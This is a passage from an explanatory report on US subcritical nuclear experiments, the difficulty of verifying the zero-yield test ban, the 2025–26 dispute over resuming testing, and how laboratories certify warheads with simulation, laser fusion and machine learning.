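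JASON assumed in 1995 that the United States would develop no new warheads, but Joggerst's experiment is for a possible new design. The treaty does not forbid this, and the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* openly states that money to modernise subcritical testing equipment supports "weapon certification", assessment of the existing stockpile, and design work on the nuclear parts of warheads. Subcritical experiments are therefore useful for design as well as maintenance, although how much designers gain from them depends on how well computer models can use the results.

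### How many experiments there have been

The United States has carried out at least 34 subcritical experiments since the first in 1997. NNSS and Kimball (2024), in *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment*, both reported that the May 2024 experiment was the 34th. NNSS counts from the 1992 moratorium, which gives the same total.

The figure for late 2026 could be one or two higher. The Department of Energy's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) lists the "Nob Hill subcritical experiment" among Livermore's achievements for October 2024 to September 2025. Nob Hill was the planned name of the experiment that took place in May 2024. Either the department credited Livermore late for that experiment, or Livermore gave the name to a later one.

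The Los Alamos series adds to the doubt. On 3 February 2026 the laboratory approved a steel vessel for a coming subcritical experiment, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Activity Report* (2026). In the week of 30 March, the board's staff watched "high-hazard nuclear operations" at PULSE and at the building where crews assemble devices. The report does not mention a shot. Such preparations have been harder to follow since July 2026 because the board has suspended many of its regular reports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026).

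Some explosions at the Nevada site should not be counted as subcritical experiments. On 30 September 2026, for example, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground there to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions elsewhere (NNSA 2026). The experiment was designed to study signals and did not compress plutonium.

The United States carried out 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2016, about one and a half a year, but only six more by May 2024. The NNSA announced in 2023 that it would speed up, and NNSS says the country is preparing for about three a year by the end of the decade, about twice the average rate before 2016 and almost four times the rate since. The number of experiments is a poor measure of how much the laboratories learn, since one with hundreds of channels of data can replace several early ones.

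### Scorpius and Zeus

The NNSA is building two new machines at PULSE that will give the laboratories information Cygnus cannot. Each will have its own room for experiments.

| Machine | What passes through the plutonium | What it shows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus | Medium-energy X-rays | At least two pictures of the implosion | In use since 2003 |
| Scorpius | X-rays from a much larger accelerator | A series of pictures late in the implosion | Expected in the early 2030s |
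| Zeus | A burst of neutrons | How close the plutonium comes to criticality | Planned start in spring 2028 |

As an implosion proceeds, the explosive compresses the plutonium, so X-rays must pass through more metal and fewer reach the detector. Scorpius is meant to overcome this with a 400-foot (120-metre) accelerator that fires four pulses of electrons, each producing an image. It will image plutonium much as DARHT images stand-in materials. Michael Furlanetto, who directs the project for Los Alamos, expects it to show how the parts of a complete weapon assembly interact. Such an assembly would still have to remain subcritical, so it could not be an unmodified warhead.

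Zeus will measure gamma rays from fission in the plutonium, which X-ray pictures don't show. It passes a strong electric current through a gas of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and squeezes the gas until some of it fuses and releases neutrons. The neutrons strike the plutonium just as the explosive compresses it, and some of them split atoms, producing the gamma rays.

How fast the gamma rays fade depends on the multiplication factor *k*. If *k* is 0.9, about 35 per cent of the neutrons remain after ten generations (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If *k* is 0.99, about 90 per cent remain. The slower the decline, the closer the plutonium is to criticality. The physicists can compare the measured decline with their computer model's prediction. They need to add neutrons from outside because a subcritical assembly makes few of its own.

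Sintay told Gibson that Zeus would let scientists examine when plutonium "achieves criticality". Taken literally, that describes a different experiment from the published plan, which is to keep the plutonium below the threshold, measure how near it comes, and calculate what would happen beyond it. An experiment is more useful to weapon designers the closer it comes to a real weapon, which passes through the threshold. Designers therefore have a reason to work near the threshold, which makes it more important that the prior evaluation is right.

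Both machines have taken a long time. The NNSA and its laboratories decided in 2014 that they needed to understand the late stages of an implosion better. If Scorpius starts operating in the early 2030s, they will have waited more than fifteen years. One difficulty is that engineers have to take the accelerator down the mine's lift in pieces, some with less than an inch of clearance. They are first testing a shorter version on the surface in North Las Vegas.

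DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) gives the latest schedule for Zeus, which is planned to start in spring 2028. The contractor had rescheduled its safety reviews to leave enough time before then. It had also delayed a review of an extra building for assembling subcritical devices because of design and procurement problems. Four of the five experiments in the Los Alamos series need Zeus, so they cannot happen before 2028 unless the laboratory moves them elsewhere.

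In December 2025 the NNSA's Nevada office approved a revised safety analysis for Zeus that resolved ten conditions and fourteen other issues from the previous version. The contractor had removed a planned fire-extinguishing system after the NNSA granted an exemption from the fire rules. The safety board had warned in October that, without one, workers might lack adequate protection if a fire set off the explosives and spread radioactive material (DNFSB's *NNSS Report for January 2026*, 2026).

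Williams asked Congress for $1.5 billion for 2027 for the NNSA's Assessment Science programme, which pays for these experiments. That sum covers building the two new test beds, Scorpius and Zeus, along with a good deal else. Even the NNSA is uncertain about the wider cost of experimenting without nuclear tests. GAO found that the agency had identified 46 investments in scientific facilities over twenty years but had not fully assessed the staff, equipment and materials it would need. In a separate review of the agency's major construction projects, GAO reported that overruns in projects under way often came from poor management by contractors, poor work by suppliers or rising prices.

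### What other nuclear powers do

The United States is the only nuclear power that publishes a running count of its subcritical experiments, so comparisons between countries rest on uneven evidence. The evidence is best for Britain and France, whose governments have described some of their work openly. Britain took part in two American subcritical experiments in Nevada, in 2002 and 2006. In 2010 it signed a treaty with France to share a hydrodynamic facility at Valduc in Burgundy, where each country can run its own experiments and keep the results secret. France closed its Pacific test site after its last explosions in 1996 and relies on simulation, lasers and hydrodynamic experiments. Outsiders therefore know which facilities exist, but little about what either country has learned.

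The evidence for Russia is older and thinner. Russian officials announced subcritical experiments at Novaya Zemlya, the country's Arctic test site, in the late 1990s. The announcements are good evidence that a programme existed, because a government has little reason to invent one. They cannot show how often Russia still experiments, or that every experiment was subcritical.

China's program is the hardest to judge. Scientists at its main weapons institute have published papers on large accelerators, of the same general type as DARHT's, that take X-ray pictures of fast-moving objects. These papers are strong evidence that China can conduct hydrodynamic experiments. Commercial satellite images show new digging at the Lop Nur test site, but the tunnels could serve many purposes, and China has released no account of its subcritical work comparable to the American one.

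The United States accuses China of a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. It also believes that China muffled the seismic signal, a technique known as decoupling, according to KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts*. In April 2026 Williams spoke to Congress of more than one explosive test. China has called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume testing, according to Thanh Niên's *Mỹ thử nghiệm nổ ngầm dưới lòng đất với mục đích gì?*, which cites Reuters. If the accusation is true, the test breached the zero-yield standard and differs in kind from the experiments described here. Whether or not it is true, the accusation is weak evidence about China's lawful programme.

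The American programme is by far the best known, but it may not be typical. A country with fewer results from past nuclear tests may learn less from each experiment and, for the same reason, want to conduct more of them.

### What neither experiment can show

Hydrodynamic and subcritical experiments both end before the stage at which a warhead would begin to release much energy. Neither can show how a supercritical chain reaction grows in a real primary or how far it gets before the metal flies apart, and the yield depends on that. Zeus will measure how neutrons behave as the plutonium approaches criticality, but physicists will have to calculate what happens beyond that point.

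In a runaway chain reaction, fission heats the plutonium to temperatures far higher than chemical explosives can produce. Hydrodynamic and subcritical tests do not reach those conditions, so they cannot show whether the boost gas would burn as planned or whether the primary would ignite the secondary.

The two methods are therefore better at finding some faults than at proving that a weapon works. If the metal moves unevenly or plutonium behaves unexpectedly, the designers know that something is wrong with the device or with their model, but a result that matches their predictions confirms only the first part of the sequence. Los Alamos scientists warn against relying on experiments that differ too much from real conditions, and the laboratory's magazine argued for testing many parts together so that "unforeseen behaviors" would not mislead them (Los Alamos National Laboratory 2025).

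Joseph Martz, who joined Los Alamos in the 1980s, described nuclear testing to Gibson as "the world's biggest shortcut", because designers could set off a weapon to see whether it worked without understanding every detail. Without new tests, they have to use computer codes to calculate what happens from the last moment they can measure through the full explosion, and check those codes against old nuclear tests and laser fusion experiments.

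## Telling a permitted experiment from a banned one

American laboratories evaluate in advance whether each experiment will stay subcritical, but other governments cannot check the result. They see new tunnels, new buildings and an occasional small tremor at the Nevada site, just as American analysts do at Novaya Zemlya and Lop Nur. If the plutonium in a sealed steel vessel went slightly supercritical for a millionth of a second, nobody outside the site would know.

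### Why the two look alike from outside

The CTBTO's monitoring network was originally meant to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Floyd told Chernenko that it now detects explosions half that size and will become more sensitive, but will never detect those with yields close to zero. American scientific reviews have put its detection threshold at about 100 tons. Both figures are far above the legal limit.

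| Energy, as TNT | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 0.1 milligrams | Fission energy of a planned American subcritical experiment |
| A few tens of grams | The most that a subcritical experiment could release |
| Under 0.45 kilograms | American hydronuclear experiments of 1958 to 1961 |
| 50 kilograms | Total blast, chemical and nuclear, that Soviet "Kolba" test vessels could hold |
| 500 tonnes | Explosion that the CTBTO can detect anywhere on Earth |

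*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at a few tens of grams. Older estimates put it below one gram.

Chemical explosives drive both subcritical and hydronuclear experiments, and fission energy equal to that of a few grams of TNT adds almost nothing to the shock the explosives send through the ground. In a passage quoted in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Subcritical Testing*, Princeton researchers Suzanne Jones and Frank von Hippel pointed out in the 1990s that seismic readings can set an upper limit on a blast's total energy and so rule out a full-scale nuclear test. But that limit is far too high to distinguish a subcritical experiment from a hydronuclear one. Air samplers do not help either, because the vessel is built to hold the radioactive debris.

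*Onsite Verification Of The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban At Very Low Yields* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, 2021) concluded that the only physical evidence available from a distance would be satellite images of suspiciously large vessels going into tunnels. A large vessel suggests that the experimenters expect a larger blast, but it could equally hold a subcritical experiment with more explosive.

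Digging is even weaker evidence of a banned test. Russia had suggested that new mining in Nevada was preparation for a nuclear test. Jill Hruby, who headed the NNSA until January 2025, addressed this in an interview with Kimball and Giacomo (2023), *Managing an Arsenal Without Nuclear Testing*. She said the tunnels were for new instruments, but called the suspicion "not a completely unreasonable thing".

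### Measuring the debris

De Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel propose checking the vessel after the experiment. When a plutonium atom splits, it leaves lighter radioactive atoms called fission products, which give off gamma rays for months or years. Each kind emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. Some of the rays pass through the steel, so an inspector can count them with a detector beside the vessel without opening it. The more atoms split, the more fission products remain. Neutrons from the reaction also make the steel slightly radioactive, which provides a second clue.

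The count depends on where the debris has settled inside the vessel. To correct for this, the inspector divides the signal from a fission product by the signal from the leftover plutonium, assuming both are spread the same way. This ratio rises roughly in proportion to the fission energy released, but it also depends on the amount of plutonium used, the thickness of the steel, the time since the experiment, and the amount of fission products the plutonium already contained.

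The method therefore measures yield, but the zero-yield standard is about whether the chain reaction grew. An experiment's yield depends on how many fissions the experimenters start with and how much the chain reaction multiplies them. If they start a billion fissions and the multiplication factor *k* is 0.9, about 10 billion atoms split in total. If they start only 66,000 and *k* stays at 1.1 for 100 generations, the total is also about 10 billion. The two experiments leave about the same amount of debris, but only the first is lawful, because its chain reaction never grew.

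A reading above a few tens of grams of TNT equivalent can prove a breach, because nobody can put enough neutrons into a subcritical assembly to release that much energy. The method would expose most of what weapon designers have historically called hydronuclear experiments, but a low reading cannot prove compliance, because an experiment that only just became supercritical could also produce one.

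The 2026 paper tried to make the yield estimate depend less on what the host discloses. The researchers simulated 66 million gamma measurements under a wide range of conditions and trained a machine-learning program to estimate the yield from them. With a one-kilogram limit, the program classified more than 95 per cent of cases correctly even when the true yield was within 100 grams of the limit. With a 10-kilogram limit, it wrongly flagged 13 per cent of 9-kilogram tests as over the limit and missed 2 per cent of 13-kilogram tests.

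All of these results come from training and testing on simulated data, because no government has released measurements from a real experiment. The program also did much worse on cases outside the range of its training data. If a real vessel or debris pattern differed from the simulated ones in some unforeseen way, the error could be larger than reported.

They also ask whether zero is the right limit. They argue that a limit on yield "might be much easier to verify" than one on criticality. They are fairly confident that tests limited to about one gram would not help a country with little knowledge of weapons science design new warheads, but they are unsure how far the limit would restrain the established nuclear powers. If inspectors could reach the vessel, one gram would be a verified limit, meaning one set where outsiders can expect to detect a breach.

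The technical case for a one-gram yield limit is reasonable, but adopting it would reopen the bargain of 1995, when governments could not agree on any permitted yield above zero. It would also legalise some slightly supercritical experiments. Anyone who sets a training-compute threshold faces a similar choice between the level that matters most and the level that inspectors can check.

### What the host would have to allow

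De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues noted in a 2023 article that laboratories usually bury their vessels after an experiment. For inspections to work, the host state would have to leave each vessel accessible until inspectors had measured it. It would also have to announce every contained experiment, since a state that wanted to cheat could otherwise show inspectors only the vessels from lawful ones.

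To guard against that, they suggested monitoring the tunnels and shafts through which vessels and plutonium enter the site, and tagging each vessel or recording natural marks in its steel so that nobody could swap it for another. Seismometers at the site would detect any undeclared explosion. The CTBTO could run most of this remotely. The technology is not exotic, but together these steps would put a weapons laboratory's most secret workplace under permanent surveillance.

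The measurement itself would reveal less about the host's work, and very little if the host were complying with the ban. According to the 2021 paper, a normal subcritical experiment releases so little fission energy that a detector might register only background radiation and traces left by the laboratory's own instruments. If the host considered even the yield secret, the detector's software could report only whether it was above or below an agreed limit.

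Inspectors could get a better estimate if they also knew the amount of plutonium, the type and thickness of the steel and the date of the experiment. But they would have to be able to trust these details, and a dishonest host would have an obvious reason to supply wrong ones. In the 2026 simulations, extra information sometimes improved the estimate, but according to the paper, wrong information would make it worse than no information at all.

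De Troullioud de Lanversin and Fichtlscherer (2024), in *Real-time Verification of Very Low-yield Tests With Prompt Gamma-rays Spectrometry*, proposed another approach, which is to record the gamma rays from fission during the experiment. In principle this comes closer to the legal criterion, because the rate at which the gamma rays increase or decrease shows whether the chain reaction is growing. The United States is building Zeus to make the same measurement, so a foreign inspector's detector would record the data that the laboratory most wants for itself.

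Neutrino detectors would protect the host's secrets best. Fission produces huge numbers of neutrinos, which pass through rock and steel almost unhindered, so a detector could stand entirely outside the experimental area. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the detector would have to be, assuming that inspectors watch for ten seconds after the explosion and detect no neutrinos. If a given yield would produce three detections on average, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors could exclude that yield with 95 per cent confidence.

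Very few neutrinos interact with the detector, so excluding a fission yield of one kilogram would require one of about 500,000 tons, more than twice the mass of the largest such detector now under construction. Even a detector that size would only help to separate subcritical experiments from larger hydronuclear ones. The method works better for the big chemical explosions that the United States sets off in Nevada to improve its monitoring. A detector of a few thousand tons, about 10 metres away, could show that fission supplied no more than 1 per cent of the energy of a 10-ton blast.

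### Offers to host observers

Researchers have been asking for openness about subcritical experiments since the American programme began. When Jones and von Hippel proposed transparency measures in the 1990s, the Energy Department had not agreed to give other countries any physical data on whether the experiments stayed subcritical.

In June 2023 Hruby told a CTBTO conference in Vienna that the United States was "open to hosting international observers" for research on verifying its subcritical experiments. She said it was also willing to work out a system for countries to monitor each other's experiments with radiation detectors. In September, at the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, American officials proposed reciprocal visits to test sites, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

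Corey Hinderstein, one of Hruby's deputies, told the Vienna conference that her agency had already taken Floyd underground to see the room where subcritical experiments take place, and that it warned his organisation before large chemical explosions so that its stations would be ready to record them (*Remarks by NNSA Deputy Administrator for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Corey Hinderstein*, 2023). Such a visit can show what equipment is in the tunnels, but not what happens to the plutonium when the explosive goes off. Hinderstein also acknowledged that her agency had a standing presidential order to stay ready for a nuclear test.

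By mid-October 2023 neither Russia nor China had accepted or rejected the American offer, and Washington had not put it to them in writing. In late November the NNSA showed a group of outside experts around the Nevada site, including de Troullioud de Lanversin and Fichtlscherer. Hruby told Kimball and Giacomo that the United States could provide video feeds and let other countries put radiation detectors inside the chamber, if those countries did the same. "So far," she said, "I would say we don't have a positive vibe." She had been told to "put more on the table", but was waiting for enough interest before working out the details.

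She thought governments need not fear for their secrets, because the experiments used "just material samples" and not weapons. That is less true of the experiments now planned, which include a new primary design and, with Scorpius, something closer to a complete weapon assembly. A detector beside such a device could reveal more than one beside a sample of metal, so the offer made in 2023 may be harder to honour in the 2030s.

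There is no public sign that a foreign government has since monitored an American subcritical experiment, or that Russia or China has offered to let anyone monitor theirs. In 2025 de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and colleagues wrote in a poster for a CTBTO conference that no established technical method or inspection protocol existed for checking compliance with the zero-yield standard at very low yields.

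### The dispute over testing "on an equal basis"

American accusations of secret nuclear tests, which Russia and China deny, go back at least to 2019, when the Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia had conducted tests that "created nuclear yield" (von Hippel 2020, *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites*). In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details of the alleged Chinese test, citing a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan on 22 June 2020 (Hudson Institute 2026, transcript of *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty*).

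Yeaw said that the signal did not fit an earthquake or the staggered blasts used in mining. He may be right, but a single large chemical explosion could also cause such a tremor, so the public evidence is inconclusive. According to an American compliance report quoted in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025), Russia's experiments had helped to improve its warhead designs whether or not they met the zero-yield standard.

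In late October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, and his co-host Aaron Stein tried to work out what he meant in a podcast (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). The Department of War tests missiles, while the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear explosions. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion, so Trump might have meant that the United States should test delivery systems, which it already did regularly.

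His officials did not clear this up. Vice President J.D. Vance said the arsenal sometimes needed testing to make sure it worked, then added that it was known to work. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, spoke of "resuming testing" with the Energy Department, which sounded more like nuclear explosions.

Yeaw gave the fullest explanation of "equal basis" in February 2026. He said it meant responding to what Russia and China were doing, not returning to huge explosions in the atmosphere. He claimed that China had prepared tests with intended yields of hundreds of tons, and said that Trump had not yet decided how to respond. Yeaw argued that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero while rivals tested at yields too small to detect. He took the phrase from a former director of Sandia who had testified against the treaty in 1999.

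The size of the disadvantage would depend on the size of the tests. Yeaw's argument is plausible for tests of hundreds of tons, since JASON found in 1995 that designers could observe the start of boosting at about 500 tons. It is weak for tests in the kilogram range. In a 2012 review, the National Academy of Sciences could not identify any significant advantage from tests below one ton. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggested in 2023 that if Russia and China were running tiny supercritical tests, they might be doing so to save money. A supercritical experiment emits many more gamma rays than a subcritical one, so it is easier to measure without the instruments on which the United States is spending more than $2 billion.

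Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. They announced no arms control talks, and Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, found no specific reductions or timetable in the text. None of the declaration's reported commitments concerns nuclear testing or access to test sites. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

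## Certifying warheads by calculation

The American laboratories use large computer programs, called codes, to calculate the part of an explosion that hydrodynamic and subcritical experiments cannot reach. The codes follow the metal, explosives and radiation in tiny time steps. In 1995 the United States built a programme around this method, called stockpile stewardship, to maintain and certify warheads through experiments, simulation and records of old tests, without new nuclear explosions.

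### Thirty years of faster computers

The physicist Annette Schaper (1997) wrote in *Test simulations and the scope of the CTBT* that, early in the programme, the laboratories wanted computers with 1,000 times the speed and storage of those they had, so that they could simulate nuclear explosions in detail. The whole stewardship programme was expected to cost $45 billion over ten years.

The laboratories passed the 1,000-fold goal within about a decade and kept going. The speeds below come from the standard benchmark for ranking supercomputers, in which the machine solves a very large set of equations.

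| Machine | Laboratory | Year | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1997 | 1.07 trillion |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore | 2005 | 281 trillion |
| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012 | 16,300 trillion |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018 | 94,600 trillion |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | 1,742,000 trillion |

El Capitan is the first exascale machine at a weapons laboratory, meaning that it can exceed a quintillion (10^18) operations per second. It was the world's fastest computer on the public ranking from November 2024 until June 2026, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). By November 2026 it had reached 1.809 quintillion operations per second but ranked second to LineShine, a machine at a national computing centre in Shenzhen, China, which reached 2.198 quintillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer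 in the world crown* (2026). LineShine's rank is not evidence that Chinese weapon designers use it.

Designers need so much speed because the work grows steeply as a simulation becomes more detailed. The code divides the device into small cells and calculates what happens in each one at each moment. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions makes them eight times as numerous and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold. George Miller, a former director of Livermore, estimates that computing power grew by a factor of ten million over thirty years (Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*). If the laboratories had used all of that growth for finer detail, their cells would now be about 56 times narrower.

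Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) gives three reasons for needing exascale machines: more accurate physics, finer detail in three dimensions, and large sets of repeated runs to estimate how uncertain a prediction is.

### What a third dimension adds

Older codes reduced the computation needed by assuming that a warhead was symmetrical about an axis, so a designer could calculate a flat slice to represent the whole. But such a code would model a small gap on one side as a groove running all the way around. Only a three-dimensional code can represent the gap accurately.

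Many questions about old warheads concern lopsided features of this kind. In Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025), Rob Neely, who runs weapon simulation at Livermore, said El Capitan would let the laboratories simulate manufacturing imperfections, environmental conditions and "abnormal and hostile environments". Miller adds to this list the engineering needed to attach a warhead to its missile or bomb casing, which earlier simulations left out.

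The new machines also cast some doubt on how complete the older calculations were. *Thuc Hoang and the Advanced Simulation and Computing team*, a Service to America Medals citation for the official who led the El Capitan project, describes most computers until recently as "too rudimentary" for a full assessment of the weapons' reliability. An award citation may well exaggerate the achievement. Still, the laboratories had by then been vouching for the stockpile for more than 25 years, so they must have relied heavily on judgement where the codes fell short.

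### Checking the codes against old explosions

Even a detailed simulation can be wrong, so the laboratories test their codes against past explosions. They simulate an old device and compare the result with the measurements taken when it was detonated.

Miller, who was responsible for more than a dozen nuclear tests in the 1970s, explains that designers in the testing era had to adjust a code to match each test, and sometimes needed different adjustments for two tests of related designs. Such a code could match past tests even if its physics was wrong, and its predictions became unreliable for designs that differed from the tested one. The laboratories now check one version of a code, often with no significant changes between tests, against every test in a broad class of warheads, such as all those that use explosives designed not to go off by accident. Miller acknowledges that no single simulation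 method yet reproduces all American tests.

The laboratories' gains include the correction of a long-standing error. Livermore developed its first two-dimensional codes for explosions in the 1960s, and when scientists applied them to real tests over the following decades, the results appeared to violate the conservation of energy, with some energy unaccounted for. Designers could work around the problem with new measurements until testing ended in 1992, after which they had to solve it. They eventually did, using better theory, faster computers and new laboratory experiments. The details are secret, so outsiders must rely on the laboratories' own account of how complete the solution is.

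Old tests also provide limited evidence. A nuclear weapon is opaque to most of its own radiation, so instruments outside it recorded little about what happened inside. Scientists could infer the total yield and a few other broad features, but seldom why a device had behaved as it did. A simulation code can therefore match the recorded yield only because two of its errors cancel.

A large and varied test record helps expose such errors, since two errors that cancel in one design are unlikely to cancel in fifty. The ban therefore preserves the advantage of the states that tested most. In The Week's *Should the US resume nuclear testing?*, Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls the gap between the American and Chinese records an "asymmetry in test data" that has annoyed officials in Beijing. Several American opponents of renewed testing told Losey (2025),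 in *Experts*, that if the United States resumed, other countries would follow and could catch up.

Even if China ran its codes on the fastest computer in the world, it would still have fewer than a twentieth as many test explosions to check them against as the United States.

### Margins and uncertainties

A code's prediction is never exact, so designers ask whether a warhead would still work if the prediction were somewhat wrong. The laboratories' formal method for answering this is called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The real values are secret, but invented numbers can illustrate the method.

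Suppose a primary must deliver at least 100 units of energy to ignite the secondary, and designers calculate that it will deliver 130, with an uncertainty of 12 in either direction. The margin is 130 − 100 = 30, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5. At a ratio of 1, the warhead would only just work if the calculation were too high by the full uncertainty, so designers want a ratio comfortably above 1.

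Designers can improve the ratio of margin to uncertainty in two ways. If they change the boost gas and raise the expected output to 160, the margin becomes 60 and the ratio 5. If they leave the warhead unchanged but halve the uncertainty to 6, through better experiments or codes, the ratio also becomes 5.

A designer may use that knowledge to change a part. A new component that is easier to manufacture might lower the expected output from 130 to 115, which reduces the margin to 15. With the earlier uncertainty of 12, the ratio would have been 1.25 and the change would have looked risky. With an uncertainty of 6, the ratio is 2.5, the same as for the original warhead at the start. Research that reduces uncertainty therefore gives a weapons laboratory room to modify designs, even if the research's only stated purpose is to maintain old ones.

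New parts usually add uncertainty. If this one adds 8 units and its errors are independent of the existing ones, the two partly cancel, and the usual rule gives a combined uncertainty of √(6² + 8²) = 10. The designer then needs a margin of 25 to keep the ratio at 2.5. If the errors could all fall in the same direction, the cautious rule is to add them, which gives 14 and requires a margin of 35, more than the original warhead had. Whether the new part is acceptable can therefore depend on how the designers combine uncertainties, which is partly a matter of judgement.

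The ratio is not a probability, and it covers only the uncertainties that someone thought to include. If the code omits an important effect, the calculated uncertainty will be too small and the ratio will look better than it should.

### Fusion in the laboratory

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore gives the laboratories data on fusion, which subcritical experiments cannot. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder about a centimetre long, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a capsule a few millimetres across, driving the rest inwards onto a small amount of deuterium and tritium, which becomes hot and dense enough to fuse. In a hydrogen bomb the primary provides the X-rays and the secondary is the target, so Schaper compared such experiments to a hydrogen bomb explosion on a laboratory scale.

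NIF's three-megajoule shot of December 2022 used 2.05 megajoules of laser light. It was the first laboratory shot to reach ignition, in the sense that the fuel gave out more energy than the laser delivered to the target. In April 2025 a shot with about the same laser energy produced 8.6 megajoules. The NNSA plans an upgrade, which GAO lists as the NIF Enhanced Fusion Yield Capability, that would raise the laser energy to about 2.6 megajoules. Livermore hopes for yields of tens of megajoules.

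The American reading of the treaty allows all of this, even though the 2025 shot released as much energy as two kilograms of TNT, slightly more than the limit the Clinton administration first wanted for hydronuclear tests. Schaper's account helps explain why the negotiators left such a large exception. Indonesia's proposal to ban simulation would also have banned laser fusion, which interested Germany and Japan as a source of electricity, and non-nuclear states would not have given up civil research.

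Weapon scientists use NIF mainly to measure how materials behave at temperatures and pressures close to those of a nuclear explosion. The laboratories put the results into their codes. Miller argues that some of these measurements were impossible even in nuclear tests, because the weapon destroyed or hid what scientists wanted to see. Schaper thought in 1997 that nobody could build new weapons from such experiments alone. That still seems right, because NIF's pea-sized or smaller capsules contain no plutonium primary and cannot show how one would perform.

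Miller also treats ignition as proof that the whole approach works, since the same combination of codes, instruments and materials science achieved it. NIF's history supports him only in part. Livermore's codes predicted ignition during a campaign that ended in 2012, but the experiments fell far short. The scientists needed ten more years and many more shots to find out why and correct their designs. They could discover the codes' errors through repeated experiments, but the test ban prevents them from checking predictions for a complete warhead that way. NIF is therefore better evidence that the laboratories can correct a faulty code than that their codes are right without a full test.

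### Machine learning and large AI models

The method of margins and uncertainties calls for very many simulations. To find out how much a prediction could be off, designers vary each uncertain input, such as the strength of the plutonium or the width of a gap, and see how the result changes. Ten uncertain inputs with only three values each give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Even El Capitan cannot run that many detailed three-dimensional simulations in a reasonable time.

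Scientists save computing time by running a sample of the combinations, training a machine-learning model on the results and using it to estimate the rest in a fraction of a second each. Any error in the simulations carries over to the estimates, so the technique shows more fully what the code predicts but adds no evidence that the code is right. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) planned from the start to run El Capitan's simulations together with large machine-learning tools.

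Official documents describe several wider uses. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) listed materials discovery, design optimisation, manufacturing, and AI assistants trained on classified data among the uses of El Capitan. It also said the machine would support work on two warheads then under development, the W87-1 and the W93. In January 2025 Los Alamos announced that it would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer it intended to move to a classified network and share with Livermore and Sandia. In July 2026 GAO described computer modelling combined with machine learning as a means to "design, certify, sustain, and assess nuclear weapons".

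The official accounts thus cover design as well as maintenance, but they contain almost nothing about results. No laboratory has published a figure for how much AI has shortened an assessment or improved a design, so they are good evidence of intentions and access but weak evidence of AI's effects.

### The annual assessment

When the United States gave up nuclear testing, it created a yearly procedure to decide whether it needed to resume. Congress wrote the procedure into law in the defence authorisation act for 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and the commander of Strategic Command, which would use the weapons in a war, must each assess the warheads and state whether a nuclear test is necessary.

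The work takes most of the year. Crews take at least one weapon of each type to the Pantex plant in Texas, where engineers inspect its components and test samples of its materials (Sandia Lab News, *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'*, 2025). Sandia also has a machine that subjects hardware to acceleration, spin, vibration and shock at once, because parts react differently when these occur together. Design teams combine the findings with their simulations and present them to the directors. The directors hear separately from an internal team assigned to find faults and from specialists at a rival laboratory. Strategic Command has its own panel of experts.

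Everyone works from the same data, so these reviews can catch a bad inference more easily than a missing measurement. Another difficulty is that the directors are judging their own laboratories' work. The commander of Strategic Command has less interest in the laboratories' budgets and a strong interest in having weapons that work, so his agreement is probably more persuasive to outsiders, who cannot read the classified reports.

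The laboratories and Strategic Command have not called for a nuclear test since the first assessment in the mid-1990s. In her letter, signed on 22 September 2025, Sandia's director, Laura McGill, said she was "absolutely confident in the stockpile". Five weeks later President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis". The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a magazine for American diplomats, asked what could have changed in so short a time.

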